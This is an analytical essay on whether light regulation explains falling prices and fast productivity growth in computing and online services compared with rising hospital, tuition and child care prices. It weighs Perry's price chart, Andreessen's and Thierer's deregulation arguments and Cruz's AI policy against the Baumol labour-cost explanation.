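# Does light regulation explain the internet's economic performance? The comparison with health care and education, and what it implies for the timing of AI rules

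## What the price and productivity figures show

Since the late 1990s, televisions, software and mobile phone service have become much cheaper in the United States, and most of them much better, while hospital stays, university tuition and child care have become much more expensive. Over the same period, the companies that build computers, write software and run online services have raised their productivity faster than any other large part of the US economy. Almost everyone in the debate accepts these trends, but they disagree about the cause.

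One popular explanation is regulation, meaning binding public rules on who may enter a market, what firms may sell, at what price and to what standard. On this account, Washington mostly left the internet alone while governments regulated hospitals and colleges heavily, and prices diverged as a result. Investors, senators and policy scholars who hold this view conclude that governments should require few approvals for artificial intelligence in advance, rely on general law and correct harms once they appear, an approach supporters call light-touch regulation. A second camp attributes the difference to labour costs and technology, which would have made these prices diverge under almost any rules. A third rejects the premise, arguing that the internet was neither unregulated nor free of cost.

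All three camps argue from the same handful of government statistics, which are easier to misread than they look.

### Prices, costs and productivity

The price a buyer pays can rise even when the seller's cost of supplying the product stays the same. For example, a public college might spend $30,000 a year on each student and charge $12,000. If the state then cuts its grant, tuition can jump even though teaching costs no more than before.

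Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for price changes. A bakery that bakes 120 loaves in the hours it used to need for 100 has raised its labour productivity by 20%. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth not explained by growth in labour, capital and other inputs. If the bakery doubles its bakers, ovens and flour and bakes twice as many loaves, its TFP is unchanged, but if it bakes 5% more bread with the same inputs, its TFP has risen by 5%.

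The output of industries such as software and health care is hard to count directly, so statisticians divide an industry's revenue by a price index, called a deflator. If revenue doubles and the industry's prices rise by 25%, its output has grown by 60%. The result is only as accurate as the price index, which has to account for changes in product quality from year to year, a correction called quality adjustment. If last year's $1,000 laptop is replaced by one that is twice as fast and also costs $1,000, statisticians record a fall in price.

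Statisticians use the same deflator to measure computer prices and to calculate computer makers' productivity, so a deflator that falls quickly also raises measured productivity. Falling prices and rising productivity are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. If the deflator overstates or understates the fall in prices, it does the same to productivity growth.

### Perry's price chart

The best-known chart of the divergence comes from Mark Perry, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Admirers call it the "Chart of the Century", and Perry updates it about every six months. The newest version follows 14 items from January 2000 to December 2025 using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Consumer Price Index, which tracks what urban households pay. Over that period, overall consumer prices rose 92.6% and average hourly wages rose 131.1%, according to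 Human Progress' *Rethinking the Cost of Living with Mark Perry's "Chart of the Century"*.

Neufeld (2026), in *Charted*, gives figures for the separate items to September 2025, using the same agency's data in a chart modelled on Perry's. The last column below divides each figure by Perry's wage growth. The three-month mismatch between the two sources changes the results only slightly.

| Item | Change in listed price since January 2000 | Hours of average pay needed, compared with 2000 |
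|---|---|---|
| Hospital services | +275% | about 60% more |
| College tuition and fees | +196% | about 30% more |
| Child care | +185% | about 25% more |
| Housing | +111% | about 10% fewer |
| New and used vehicles | +25% | about 45% fewer |
| Mobile phone service | −43% | about 75% fewer |
| Toys | −74% | about 90% fewer |
| Software | −75% | about 90% fewer |
| Televisions | −98% | about 99% fewer |

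The official hospital price index rose another 1.6% between September and December 2025, bringing the increase over the whole period to about 280%, according to the *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. Polora's *Since 2000, US pay rose 137%. Which prices rose faster?* (2026) compares hospital prices with wages. The average worker earned $13.74 an hour in January 2000 and $32.60 in September 2026, but would have needed $54.33 to keep pace with hospital prices.

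Perry plots listed prices in nominal dollars, without adjusting for general inflation, so a line can climb for 25 years while the item becomes easier to afford. Ten of the 14 items rose in dollars, but Human Progress identifies only five that rose faster than wages: hospital services, medical care services, college tuition, college textbooks and child care. Housing, food, clothing, furnishings and new cars rose in dollars but took fewer hours of work to buy. The other four items fell in dollars: televisions, toys, software and mobile phone service.

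Cars and toys don't fit the regulatory explanation well. Federal law sets crash and emissions standards for cars and limits lead and small parts in toys, yet both became much more affordable. People who cite the chart often list cars among the goods whose prices fell, but car prices rose in dollars. The chart has no line for the internet. The closest categories are software and mobile service, and mobile operators work under federal spectrum licences. Search, email and social networks cannot appear because their users pay nothing.

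Perry's own commentary is more cautious than much of what others have based on it. Perry (2018), discussing an earlier edition, listed three observations that people had drawn from the divergence: prices rose most where government was most involved, through funding or regulation; services rose in price while manufactured goods fell; and prices fell most where foreign competition was strongest. These are hard to separate because the 14 items rank in nearly the same order on all three. A hospital stay is closely regulated, publicly subsidised, made up mostly of skilled labour and impossible to import, and a television is close to the opposite on every count.

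Perry's choice of items hides cases that would help to separate the three explanations. The price of car maintenance and repair, which Perry leaves out, rose 168% between January 2000 and September 2026, by Polora's count, much more than pay did. The price of restaurant meals and other food away from home rose 139%, slightly more than pay. Few people would call garages heavily regulated, or say that the government pays their customers' bills. But like hospitals, they depend on hands-on work that cannot be imported.

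John Tamny, the editor of RealClearMarkets, raises a similar objection from the free-market side. He accepts that government does harm but doubts that the chart demonstrates it. Conservatives blame federal student loans for rising college prices, he notes, yet tuition has also risen at private schools for younger pupils, and the federal government does not lend to those families. He attributes the increases to a richer world bidding more for a limited number of places. He offers no figures, so his argument is a reason for doubt more than a finding.

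### How far to trust the lines

The hospital line is the steepest on the chart and also the least reliable. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, has its own price indexes for consumer spending, published in FRED's *Personal consumption expenditures* tables. With 2017 set at 100, its index for hospitals and nursing homes together was 61.1 in 2000, and its index for hospitals alone was 125.3 in 2025. The two series don't cover quite the same thing, so joining them gives only a rough estimate, but it implies that hospital prices a little more than doubled between 2000 and 2025, while in the CPI they nearly quadrupled.

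*Service costs aren't exploding anymore*, an essay by the economics blogger Noah Smith on Noahpinion, compares health prices with prices in general on both the CPI and the BEA's measure. The gap is larger on the CPI, partly because the two indexes weight housing and health care differently and partly because the BEA makes more effort to account for better treatment. Smith quotes a 2016 literature review from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which suggested that after full quality adjustment health prices may even have fallen relative to other prices. The Texas Hospital Association's *The "Chart of the Century"* favors the Producer Price Index, which tracks what insurers and other payers actually reimburse, and reports a much smaller rise on that index. The association has an interest in favoring that index, but the BEA figures point in the same direction.

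Hospitals are also only part of medicine. Medical care prices as a whole grew 33% more than overall consumer prices between January 2000 and October 2026, according to KFF's *How Does Medical Inflation Compare to Inflation* (2026). That gap is far smaller than the one for hospital prices.

Quality adjustment distorts the other end of the chart. BLS treats a larger, sharper television at the same price as a price cut, and these cuts compound over 25 years. The 98% fall therefore doesn't mean that a $1,000 set from 2000 now has a $20 successor. BLS lists no special quality adjustment for toys, so the drop in their prices needs another explanation. Statisticians can measure a better screen much more easily than a better chance of surviving a heart attack. The figures therefore capture more of the improvement in electronics than in hospital care, and the chart exaggerates the gap between their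 price trends.

Neufeld puts the rise in child care prices at 185% by September 2025, while Global Markets Investor's *The rise in the prices of necessities this century has been massive* puts the rise for "childcare and nursery school" at 152% by June of that year. Three months of price increases cannot explain the gap, which probably exists because BLS publishes one index that combines child care with tuition and school fees, and others that do not. On the lower figure, child care prices have risen only slightly more than wages. The tuition line tracks published fees and, according to Smith, leaves out the financial aid that many students receive.

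Every line on the chart also looks equally important, but the categories make up different shares of household budgets. Fortune (2026) reported that college tuition made up 1.35% of the CPI basket in December 2025, and day care and preschool just under 0.7%. These are averages, and a family with two small children can spend a much larger share of its budget on child care.

The usual wage series covers production and nonsupervisory workers, about 82% of private employees, and excludes benefits. Employers pay for much of American health insurance through benefits, so the series excludes a part of pay that has gone straight into medical care. It also moves when the mix of workers changes. Average pay rose 4.2% in April 2020, when large numbers of lower-paid workers were losing their jobs.

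Smith finds that health spending stopped growing as a share of the US economy after about 2009, and that tuition has fallen in inflation-adjusted terms since the pandemic. Smith judges that health care is probably more affordable than it was in 2000, based on median income and the BEA's prices. Child care is the exception and is still getting less affordable. Any explanation of why service prices soared also has to cover why several of them later stopped soaring.

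Prices still diverge after all these corrections. Electronics and software became much cheaper, while hospital and college prices did not fall in dollar terms under any reasonable adjustment. But the increase in hospital prices may be less than half of what the chart shows, and much of the gap in health and education opened before 2010.

### Information technology and productivity

The strongest figure for the digital side of the comparison is its contribution to productivity growth. The Chicago Fed's *Concentrated Growth* (2025) divides the private business economy into 15 sectors and measures how much each added to total factor productivity (TFP) growth between 1988 and 2023. Information technology produced about 8% of value added (sales minus purchased inputs) but accounted for about 45% of TFP growth.

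The calculation multiplies each sector's TFP growth by a weight, the sector's total sales divided by the value added of the whole private business economy. The weights add up to more than one because sales include goods that other firms buy as inputs. This counts the benefit to those firms, such as a carmaker that installs a better chip. Information technology had a weight of about 0.14 and its TFP grew 2.9% a year, so it contributed roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. The rest of the private business economy had a weight more than ten times as large, but its TFP grew only 0.31% a year, so it contributed about 0.5 points. Construction did worst, with TFP falling about 0.6% a year.

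Real output in the information technology sector rose about 24-fold between 1988 and 2023, while the price of a unit of that output fell by almost 70%. The sector's share of value added rose only from 7.6% to 8.8%. Customers received a large part of the gain through lower prices. This is the best evidence for the claim that information technology did very well, whatever the reason.

The 45% figure is weaker evidence about the internet because the Chicago Fed's sector combines computer and electronics manufacturing, software and other publishing, broadcasting and telecommunications, data processing and internet publishing, and computer systems design. The sector's lead also began before the policy that supporters of light regulation credit for it. Information technology outpaced the rest of the economy in every half-decade from the late 1980s onwards, with the widest gap in 1995–99, but Congress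 and the White House settled their hands-off internet policy only in the second half of the 1990s. Supporters can still argue that the policy widened or sustained the lead.

According to an earlier Chicago Fed letter, most research on the productivity revival after 1995 found that the bulk of the speed-up in total factor productivity (TFP) occurred outside the industries that produce technology. If so, some of the internet's benefit shows up in the figures for shops, banks and warehouses, whose rules differ widely.

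The most obvious comparison is between output per hour in computer manufacturing and in hospitals. It is easy to make, because the Chicago Fed publishes quarterly growth in output per hour for 87 industries, but much of the result depends on how the deflators adjust for quality. If workers assemble as many computers an hour as last year, and each is twice as powerful but sells at the same price, their measured output per hour about doubles even though nothing on the assembly line has changed. If a nurse looks after the same number of patients and more of them survive, measured output per hour may not rise at all.

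Estimates of hospital productivity depend heavily on which of the two hospital price indexes is used. If a hospital's revenue quadrupled between 2000 and 2025 while its staff worked 50% more hours, using the CPI as the deflator would put its output up about 5% and its output per hour down 30%. Using the rougher BEA figure, its output would have nearly doubled and its output per hour would have risen 30%. Computers would very probably stay ahead of hospitals under either index, but the size of the gap is too uncertain to base policy on.

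### What people gain from free services

GDP adds up what buyers pay, so it counts a free service only indirectly, if at all. A search engine earns its money from advertisers, and the national accounts treat advertising as a cost of the firms that buy it. The accounts don't record the user's benefit from finding a doctor or a bus timetable. Economists use the term "consumer surplus" for the benefit a person gets beyond the price paid.

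In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2019), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to estimate how much online services are worth to their users. They offered large samples of Americans a choice between keeping a service and giving it up for varying sums of money. The median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, about $8,400 for email and about $3,600 for digital maps. Those choices were hypothetical, but the researchers made some of the Facebook offers real, and the median user in 2016 wanted about $48 to give it up for a month.

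These sums are large enough to matter, and they help the case for the internet because price charts and productivity tables leave them out. But they don't measure how the internet's contribution to the economy compares with that of hospitals. Someone whose appendix is about to burst would also demand a great deal of money to go without surgery, and GDP leaves out that surplus too. A fair comparison would count the surplus from both the internet and health care, and I know of no price index that does.

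### What else differs between the industries

A confounder is a third factor that affects both how much an industry is regulated and how it performs. Hospitals and software companies differ in many ways besides regulation, so comparing them introduces many confounders. The later evidence has to account for at least five.

Labour intensity is the most familiar explanation for rising prices in health care and education. These services depend heavily on the time of workers such as nurses, teachers and child care staff. Employers have to compete for those workers with industries whose productivity is growing much faster, so prices rise even without new rules. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

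Exposure to imports also helps explain the difference in prices. Factories in Asia could make toys and televisions for American shops, but hospital care had to be provided locally. Cheap imports would have pushed toy and television prices down whatever American regulators did.

Prices also depend on who pays. Insurers and government programmes pay most hospital bills, and grants and loans cover much of tuition, so the person choosing the service often does not face the full price. Perry's phrase "government involvement" covers both subsidies and rules. They need separate treatment because a subsidy can raise prices in an industry with hardly any rules, and a country could cut either without the other.

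Governments tend to step in where buyers cannot judge quality for themselves. A patient, for example, cannot inspect a surgeon the way a shopper inspects a television. Because quality is also hard for statisticians to measure in these industries, they are most likely to miss improvements in the most regulated ones, which will look unproductive for that reason alone.

Industries also differ in risk, and regulation follows risk. Legislators wrote hospital and drug rules because mistakes there kill people, and an industry with such risks would spend heavily on training, checking and spare capacity even without inspections. RegData, a dataset that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations, lets researchers compare how many rules different industries face. These counts alone cannot show whether the rules made an industry expensive or the danger led to both the rules and the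 expense.

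## The argument that light regulation made the difference

In March 2023 Marc Andreessen published the best-known version of the regulation argument in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, a newsletter post built around Perry's price chart. Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the browser that brought the web to a mass audience, and co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI companies. He wrote that Americans live in "two different economies". Companies in one can use new technology to cut prices and improve quality, but companies in the other, which includes health care, education and housing, can't, and prices there are "going to the moon". He expected the trend to end with a wall-sized television that costs $100 and a four-year degree that costs $1 million.

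Andreessen blames high prices on monopolies, oligopolies and cartels protected by regulation, occupational licensing and price-setting. In less regulated sectors, he says, technology "whips through" and prices fall every year.

He also wrongly says the chart's prices are adjusted for inflation, and he groups housing with hospitals and colleges even though housing prices rose less than wages.

### How restricted supply raises prices

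Andreessen explained how this works in a second post, *Followup To Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*. Rules first limit who may supply a service, so supply cannot grow with demand. Governments then subsidise the service, which raises demand and pushes up the price.

Suppose a town's licensing board allows only ten dentists, who can do 20,000 check-ups a year in total and fill every appointment at $100. The government then offers to pay half of any bill. More people want check-ups, but no new dentist can open, so the dentists can raise the price to $200. Patients still pay $100 each, the town gets the same 20,000 check-ups, and the dentists keep the whole subsidy. If new dentists could open freely, the price would stay closer to $100 and the subsidy would mostly pay for extra check-ups.

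Andreessen argues that the restrictions last because the firms they protect defend them. He accepts that many consumer-protection rules begin with good intentions, but says established companies soon turn them against new competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that regulators come to serve the established firms they oversee. The methods he lists include lobbying, campaign contributions and well-paid jobs for former officials.

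Firms that profit from a rule have more reason to defend it than their customers have to oppose it. If a rule costs each of a million customers $5 a year and the money is split evenly among ten firms, each firm gains $500,000. The firms will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but hardly any customers will write a letter to save $5.

Andreessen says established firms fear new technology more than any other change because it could end a comfortable business, so they use their influence to keep out new methods as well as new firms. Prices keep rising, which gives the firms more to protect, and the cycle repeats.

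Andreessen offers little evidence for these steps beyond the chart. His one specific example is banking, where he says the creation of new banks virtually ended after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. But the law followed a financial crisis, and interest rates were near zero, which reduced what banks could earn on loans. The crisis and the low rates would each have discouraged people from opening a bank.

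### Two claims that need different evidence

Andreessen treats two claims as one. The first is that subsidies push up prices because rules restrict supply, and the second is that rules keep out technology that would make services cheaper to provide. Either could be true without the other. The dentists in the example could buy every new scanner on the market and still keep the subsidy for themselves. A service with no subsidy could stay expensive because the law requires a person to do work that a machine could do.

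If subsidies and restricted supply are to blame, prices should rise faster than the cost of providing the service, with the difference going to owners as profit or to staff as higher pay. Researchers can check whether prices jump when a government makes a grant or an insurance scheme more generous, and whether they jump more where it is harder for new providers to open. If rules are blocking technology, the cost of providing the service should itself stay high because productivity grows slowly. Researchers can test this by comparing productivity and the spread of new methods across industries, or before and after a change in the rules.

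The subsidy claim also does not easily explain why prices rose for so long. In the example, the price rises from $100 to $200 and then stops. For a subsidy to explain 25 years of rising hospital prices, it would have to keep growing, or the limits on supply would have to keep tightening. Blocked technology could more easily explain a steady rise, because the productivity gap with other industries would widen every year. Andreessen therefore needs the technology claim to account for the long trend. That claim is harder to prove because it depends on what firms would have done with methods they never got to use.

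The two claims also call for different remedies. A government that accepted the subsidy claim could license more providers or cut the subsidy. A government that accepted the technology claim would change the rules on how providers work, for example by letting nurses or software do tasks reserved for doctors.

### Thierer's case for permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer (2014) had made a companion argument nine years earlier in *Permissionless Innovation*, while at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. He asks whether inventors should need official approval before they launch a product. Under what he calls the precautionary principle, officials hold a new product back until its developers prove it will do no harm. Under permissionless innovation, officials let it go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm,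 and deal with problems as they appear.

The practical difference is who has the burden of proof. Developers can rarely show in advance that something new is harmless, and critics can rarely show that it will be disastrous, so whichever side has the burden will often lose.

Thierer's main point is that people notice the harm a bad product does but not the useful products that nobody built because approval was too slow or expensive. He predicts that a precautionary policy will bring fewer services, lower quality, higher prices and slower growth. He also wants to extend the internet's default of light regulation to the physical economy, including drones, smart cars and home genetic tests.

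This is the weakest part of his case. Correcting harms afterwards works well when mistakes are easy to reverse. Replacing a faulty heart valve in thousands of patients is much harder than fixing a faulty website, which an engineer can do overnight.

The early internet is one of his examples. In 1982 an MIT handbook warned students that it was illegal to send email for profit over ARPAnet, the government network from which the internet grew. Online commerce took off once the internet opened to business in the early 1990s. But the ban was a condition of using a network that the government had paid for, so the episode is as much an example of opening up a public asset as of lifting regulation.

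Thierer's comparison of computing with telecommunications is stronger. *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (Thierer 2023), a paper for the free-market R Street Institute, describes cable, satellite and wireless as "born in regulatory captivity" because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already had power over them. It describes computing as "born free". Apple and Microsoft did not need a licence to launch a new computer or program, though general consumer law still applied to them.

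Thierer blames the FCC's licensing policy in the 1950s for holding back DuMont, a would-be national television network, and notes that viewers then waited about 30 years for Fox to become the fourth national network. Broadcasters lobbied against cable and later against satellite radio. Until the 1990s, FCC officials decided who received radio spectrum, although in 1959 the economist Ronald Coase had proposed selling it to the highest bidder.

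These cases are more informative than a comparison between televisions and hospitals. Telecommunications and computing both rely on electronics, both gained from cheaper chips, and neither needs nearly as much hands-on labour as a hospital, so fewer confounders affect the comparison. The cases also provide specific names and dates for the regulatory capture that Andreessen describes only in general terms. But the campaign against satellite radio failed, and Thierer accepts that broadcasters and regulators could slow cable and wireless but not stop them. Decades of delay are harmful, but they support a weaker claim than Andreessen's, that innovation in the regulated sectors is "virtually forbidden".

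Thierer's history also offers an answer to the objection that information technology was already pulling ahead before Washington settled its internet policy. If computing never had its own regulator, an early lead would be expected. On this account, the choices of the 1990s matter because they kept the internet out of the FCC's older system. Thierer highlights three: opening the network to business, passing a telecommunications law that barely mentioned the internet, and publishing a White House framework in 1997 that called for the private sector to lead.

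The R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024), also by Thierer, quotes Ira Magaziner, the Clinton adviser who helped write that framework, describing the policy as governments "agreeing not to act". Thierer considers the policy vindicated, noting that the digital economy made up about 10% of US GDP in 2022. That figure cannot show how large the sector would have been under a different policy.

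### Cruz's case for leaving AI alone

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has based an AI policy on this history. In his opening statement at a May hearing, recorded in the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he said the country faced "a fork in the road" between its own tradition of entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command and control policies". He credited the light regulation of the 1990s with five straight years of record gains in productivity and investment by 2000, and with much of America's economic lead over Europe. He urged Congress to treat AI the same way. He also rejected milder measures such as official guidance on best practices, which he thinks could stifle innovation too.

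The dates fit his account loosely. One of the laws he cites, a moratorium on new internet taxes, passed in 1998, more than halfway through the five-year run.

Thierer told a House subcommittee the same month that AI would be either "born free" or born in "a regulatory cage", and backed a temporary moratorium on state AI rules. He argued that existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products already cover most of the harms people fear.

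Cruz introduced his own bill, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. As Kraus (2026) describes it in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, a company could ask a federal agency for a waiver of up to two years from a regulation that affects its use of AI. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House science office, which could also renew waivers for a total of up to ten years. The waivers would not cover federal statutes or state laws.

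That limit weakens the link between Cruz's bill and Andreessen's complaint. States license doctors and teachers, so a federal waiver would leave in place some of the barriers Andreessen complains about most. Cruz's wider argument is mainly about new rules for AI, while Andreessen's posts are about existing rules for hospitals, schools and builders. Someone could think that medical licensing holds back technology and still want safety tests for powerful AI models, or could oppose both new AI rules and any loosening of medical licensing.

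### Why Andreessen thinks AI will change little

Although he invests in AI, Andreessen wrote in 2023 that it is "already illegal for most of the economy" and so could not cause mass unemployment, however good it became.

Andreessen starts from each sector's share of the economy. If a family spends $1,000 on electronics and $1,000 on tuition, and then the price of electronics halves while tuition doubles, electronics fall from half of the total to a fifth, assuming the family buys the same amount of each. He extends this trend until regulated sectors account for 99% of GDP and nearly everyone works where AI is not allowed to replace them.

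The arithmetic is correct, but it would be the same whatever made the expensive sectors slow, so it doesn't support the claim that regulation did. It also assumes that people keep buying as much when prices rise. Noah Smith noted that health spending stopped growing as a share of the US economy after about 2009, which is hard to reconcile with a steady rise towards 99%.

Andreessen has repeated the argument several times since, in varying words. In *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he said there was a risk that doctor licensing and teachers' unions would "basically outlaw" AI in health care and education. He also advised governments to apply existing rules to the uses of AI, for example by requiring drug approval for medicines that AI helps to design, rather than regulate AI itself. But by his own account,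 existing rules are a large part of what keeps technology out of medicine.

By October 2025 Andreessen's claim was narrower. Burleigh (2025), in *Billionaire investor Marc Andreessen says AI destroying jobs and making everyone poor*, quotes him as saying that "a significant percentage" of American jobs are licensed, unionised or in the civil service, so AI cannot replace the people who do them. He also said that ChatGPT was almost certainly a better doctor than the listener's own but "can't be your doctor".

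The argument has reached the Federal Reserve, where Andreessen co-leads a task force on jobs and productivity for the chairman, Kevin Warsh. At a San Francisco Fed conference in November 2026, he said health care, education and housing "are not legally allowed to have rapid change" and warned that economic growth might stagnate (Brown 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). If the Fed accepted this, it would expect less growth from AI when setting interest rates.

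Erik Wexler, who runs Providence, a large non-profit health system, told the same conference that tools that transcribe appointments save some of its doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. This counts against the claim that AI is illegal in medicine, but it fits the weaker claim that the law lets software help doctors but not replace them. Patients would gain most if doctors used the hours to see more people, and they would pay less only if the hospital passed on the savings.

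### What the argument predicts

Andreessen, Thierer and Cruz mostly argue from history and from a single chart, but their position has consequences that researchers can check.

| If light regulation made the difference | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Productivity grows more slowly in heavily regulated industries, including when their labour needs and exposure to imports are similar | Lightly regulated services that depend on hands-on work, such as car repair, do no better than hospitals |
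| When governments remove rules, new firms enter, productivity rises and prices fall compared with other industries | Prices and productivity stay on their earlier path |
| Subsidies raise prices most where new providers find it hardest to open | Prices rise just as much where anyone can open |
| Countries with lighter rules lead in the same industry | Countries with similar rules end up far apart |
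| AI changes licensed work slowly, even where it performs well | Hospitals and schools make large gains from AI under unchanged rules |

Deregulation is an imperfect test of the effect of light regulation, because new technology can itself lead to deregulation, and some of the gains that follow would have come anyway. In Thierer's history, cable and wireless were already becoming practical when the old rules began to weaken in the 1970s and 1980s, and he says rapid progress in unregulated sectors made lawmakers more open to reform. The most convincing cases are those in which a government loosened its rules for reasons unrelated to the industry's prospects, or in which one state changed its rules and a similar state did not.

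Andreessen's posts give no estimate of the size of any effect, which matters as much as its direction. If rules slowed hospitals' productivity growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year, the first prediction in the table would be correct, but the rules would have added only about 2.5% to hospital costs over 25 years in which hospital prices at least doubled.

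## The argument that labour costs and technology made the difference

Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 took four players about 40 minutes to perform at its premiere in 1826, and it still does. Workers in other fields have become far more productive since then, and wages have risen as a result. *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) puts the average production worker's wage, adjusted for inflation, at $1.14 an hour in 1826 and $26.44 in 2010. At those wages, the quartet's 2.66 hours of labour cost about $3 in 1826 and about $70 in 2010. The performance became 23 times as expensive even though the players were no less efficient and string quartets faced no new regulation.

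In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol used the string quartet to explain why some services keep getting more expensive. Playing a quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in 1826, but musicians still earning 1826 wages would have left for better-paid work, so audiences had to pay them more. Some economists call this Baumol effect "cost disease", a name Helland and Tabarrok dislike because the price rises only when other industries are doing well. If Baumol's explanation is right, hospital and college prices would have risen relative to television prices even under much lighter rules.

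### How the price of teaching can double

Suppose an economy has two industries, computers and teaching, and labour is the only cost. A worker can make one computer a day or teach one class a day. Then computer makers find a way to make two a day, while teachers still teach one class.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computers per worker per day | 1 | 2 |
| Classes per worker per day | 1 | 1 |
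| Daily wage in both industries | $200 | $400 |
| Price of a computer | $200 | $200 |
| Price of a class | $200 | $400 |

A day's work in a computer factory now brings in $400, and competition for staff raises the wage to that amount. Schools have to match it or lose their teachers, so a class costs $400. If the factories had instead cut the price of a computer to $100 and left the wage at $200, a class would still have cost as much as two computers, up from one.

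In both computer manufacturing and teaching, the price is the wage divided by output per worker. The wage is the same in both, so the price of a class relative to a computer changes only when productivity grows faster in one industry than in the other. If productivity grows 4% a year in computers and 1% a year in teaching, the price of classes relative to computers rises about 3% a year.

People can still afford the more expensive service. The economy used to produce 50 computers and 50 classes a day, with 50 workers in each industry. If ten computer workers now move into teaching, the remaining 40 can make 80 computers a day and the 60 teachers can teach 60 classes.

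If a class always takes one day to teach, it always costs one day's pay. So when productivity in a service doesn't grow at all, the Baumol effect should raise its price as fast as wages and no faster. On the Consumer Price Index, hospital prices have risen much faster than wages since 2000, so something else must explain much of the increase. On the Bureau of Economic Analysis's index they have not, and the Baumol effect alone could account for the whole increase. How much of the increase is left for regulation to explain therefore depends on which price index is used.

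The example also assumes that workers can change industries freely. If the government limited the number of teachers, their pay could rise above $400, and the extra pay would come from the limit, not from the computer factories.

### Why digital goods went the other way

Uneven productivity growth explains both why computers became cheaper and why string quartet performances became more expensive. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) report that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. They estimate that total factor productivity in computers and electronics grew 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017. The Chicago Fed's figure of 2.9% covers a wider sector and measures productivity against total sales instead of value added, so the two don't conflict.

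Software is cheap because copying it costs almost nothing. Suppose a program costs $10 million to write. With 10,000 customers, each has to pay $1,000, but with 10 million, each has to pay only $1. If programmers' wages then double, the Baumol effect adds $1 to the price for each of those 10 million customers. A teacher's pay, by contrast, is spread over only the 25 or so children in the room, and a doctor's over the patients they can see in a day.

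Many online services also become more useful as more people join, which economists call a network effect. Ten people on a messaging service can form 45 pairs, and 20 people can form 190, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the number of possible conversations. The company hardly has to hire anyone to serve the extra members. The network effect attracts customers, which spreads the cost of the software over more people, but it can also make a large service hard for a newcomer to challenge.

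None of this needs light regulation, although heavy regulation could have prevented it. If the law had required a trained adviser to sit with every user of a tax program, the program would have needed almost as much labour per customer as an accountant's office.

Jones and Tonetti also report figures that are awkward for the light-regulation explanation. Total factor productivity in publishing, a category that includes software, grew only 1.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, compared with 1.7% in car manufacturing, which has to meet crash and emissions standards. The publishing category also includes older businesses such as newspapers and books, which may pull its figure down. Even so, the spectacular growth was in making machines rather than in publishing software.

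### Helland and Tabarrok's case

Tabarrok did not set out to defend regulation. He began the work expecting regulation, bureaucracy, monopoly and the Baumol effect each to explain part of the rise in prices, but concluded that "it's almost all Baumol effect" (quoted in Cochrane 2019). The book's publisher, the Mercatus Center, also published Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation*.

Helland and Tabarrok's main argument is that Americans bought more health care and education as prices rose, with more doctors per person, more teachers per pupil and more young people in college. If regulation had made these services more expensive to provide and nothing else had changed, people would have bought less of them. The Baumol effect fits the increase because the productivity growth that raises the price of services also raises customers' incomes.

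The two economists don't apply the theory to subway construction. Building a line in New York or Los Angeles costs two to ten times as much as in cities in other rich countries, and they blame union contracts that require inefficient methods and a legal system that gives many people a veto. Buyers responded as they normally do to a high price, by buying less and making do with old tunnels and sewers.

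They also argue that the same thing happened in industries that have little else in common. After inflation, the price of a new car roughly halved between 1950 and 2016, while the price of car repair rose about 75%. Legal, accounting and other professional services more than tripled in price. Overall, the prices of goods fell by almost half relative to other prices, and those of services rose by more than half. The only services with large price falls in the official data were telecommunications, air travel and car rental, which rely more on equipment than on workers' time. Helland and Tabarrok say online film and music distribution avoids the Baumol effect for the same reason.

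Car repair is better evidence for this argument than legal services, because garages face few rules and get no subsidies. Lawyers need a licence, and limits on who may practise could have raised their fees.

Helland and Tabarrok also compared prices and federal rules across 139 industries and found little sign that regulation drove the price increases.

### Slow industries and the rest of the economy

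William Nordhaus had already tested the theory in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), which compared American industries between 1948 and 2001. Those with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices and falling relative output. The fall in relative output doesn't contradict Helland and Tabarrok. In the two-industry example, teaching rose from 50 classes a day to 60, but computer output rose from 50 to 80, so teaching's relative output fell.

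Part of the link between rising prices and slow productivity growth may be a measurement error, because any improvement the deflator misses makes an industry look both more expensive and less productive. Helland and Tabarrok reply that the gap is too big for measurement errors to explain, since productivity in manufacturing grew sixfold relative to health, education and government services between 1950 and 2010. Their reply is good evidence for the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for its size.

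More fundamentally, Nordhaus's test cannot rule out regulation as a cause of slow productivity growth. If regulation had slowed an industry's productivity, its relative prices would also have risen, and Nordhaus would have found the same pattern.

Baumol also worried that the whole economy would slow down as workers moved into industries with slow productivity growth. Services grew from about 60% of the US economy in 1950 to about 80% in 2018. Helland and Tabarrok cite a calculation by the economist Dietz Vollrath that this kind of shift cut annual productivity growth from 0.5% to 0.4% between 2000 and 2015. They add that the Baumol effect should fade, because industries with fast productivity growth have less power to pull up wages elsewhere as they shrink. That weakens Andreessen's projection that regulated sectors will reach 99% of GDP because their prices rise faster than others.

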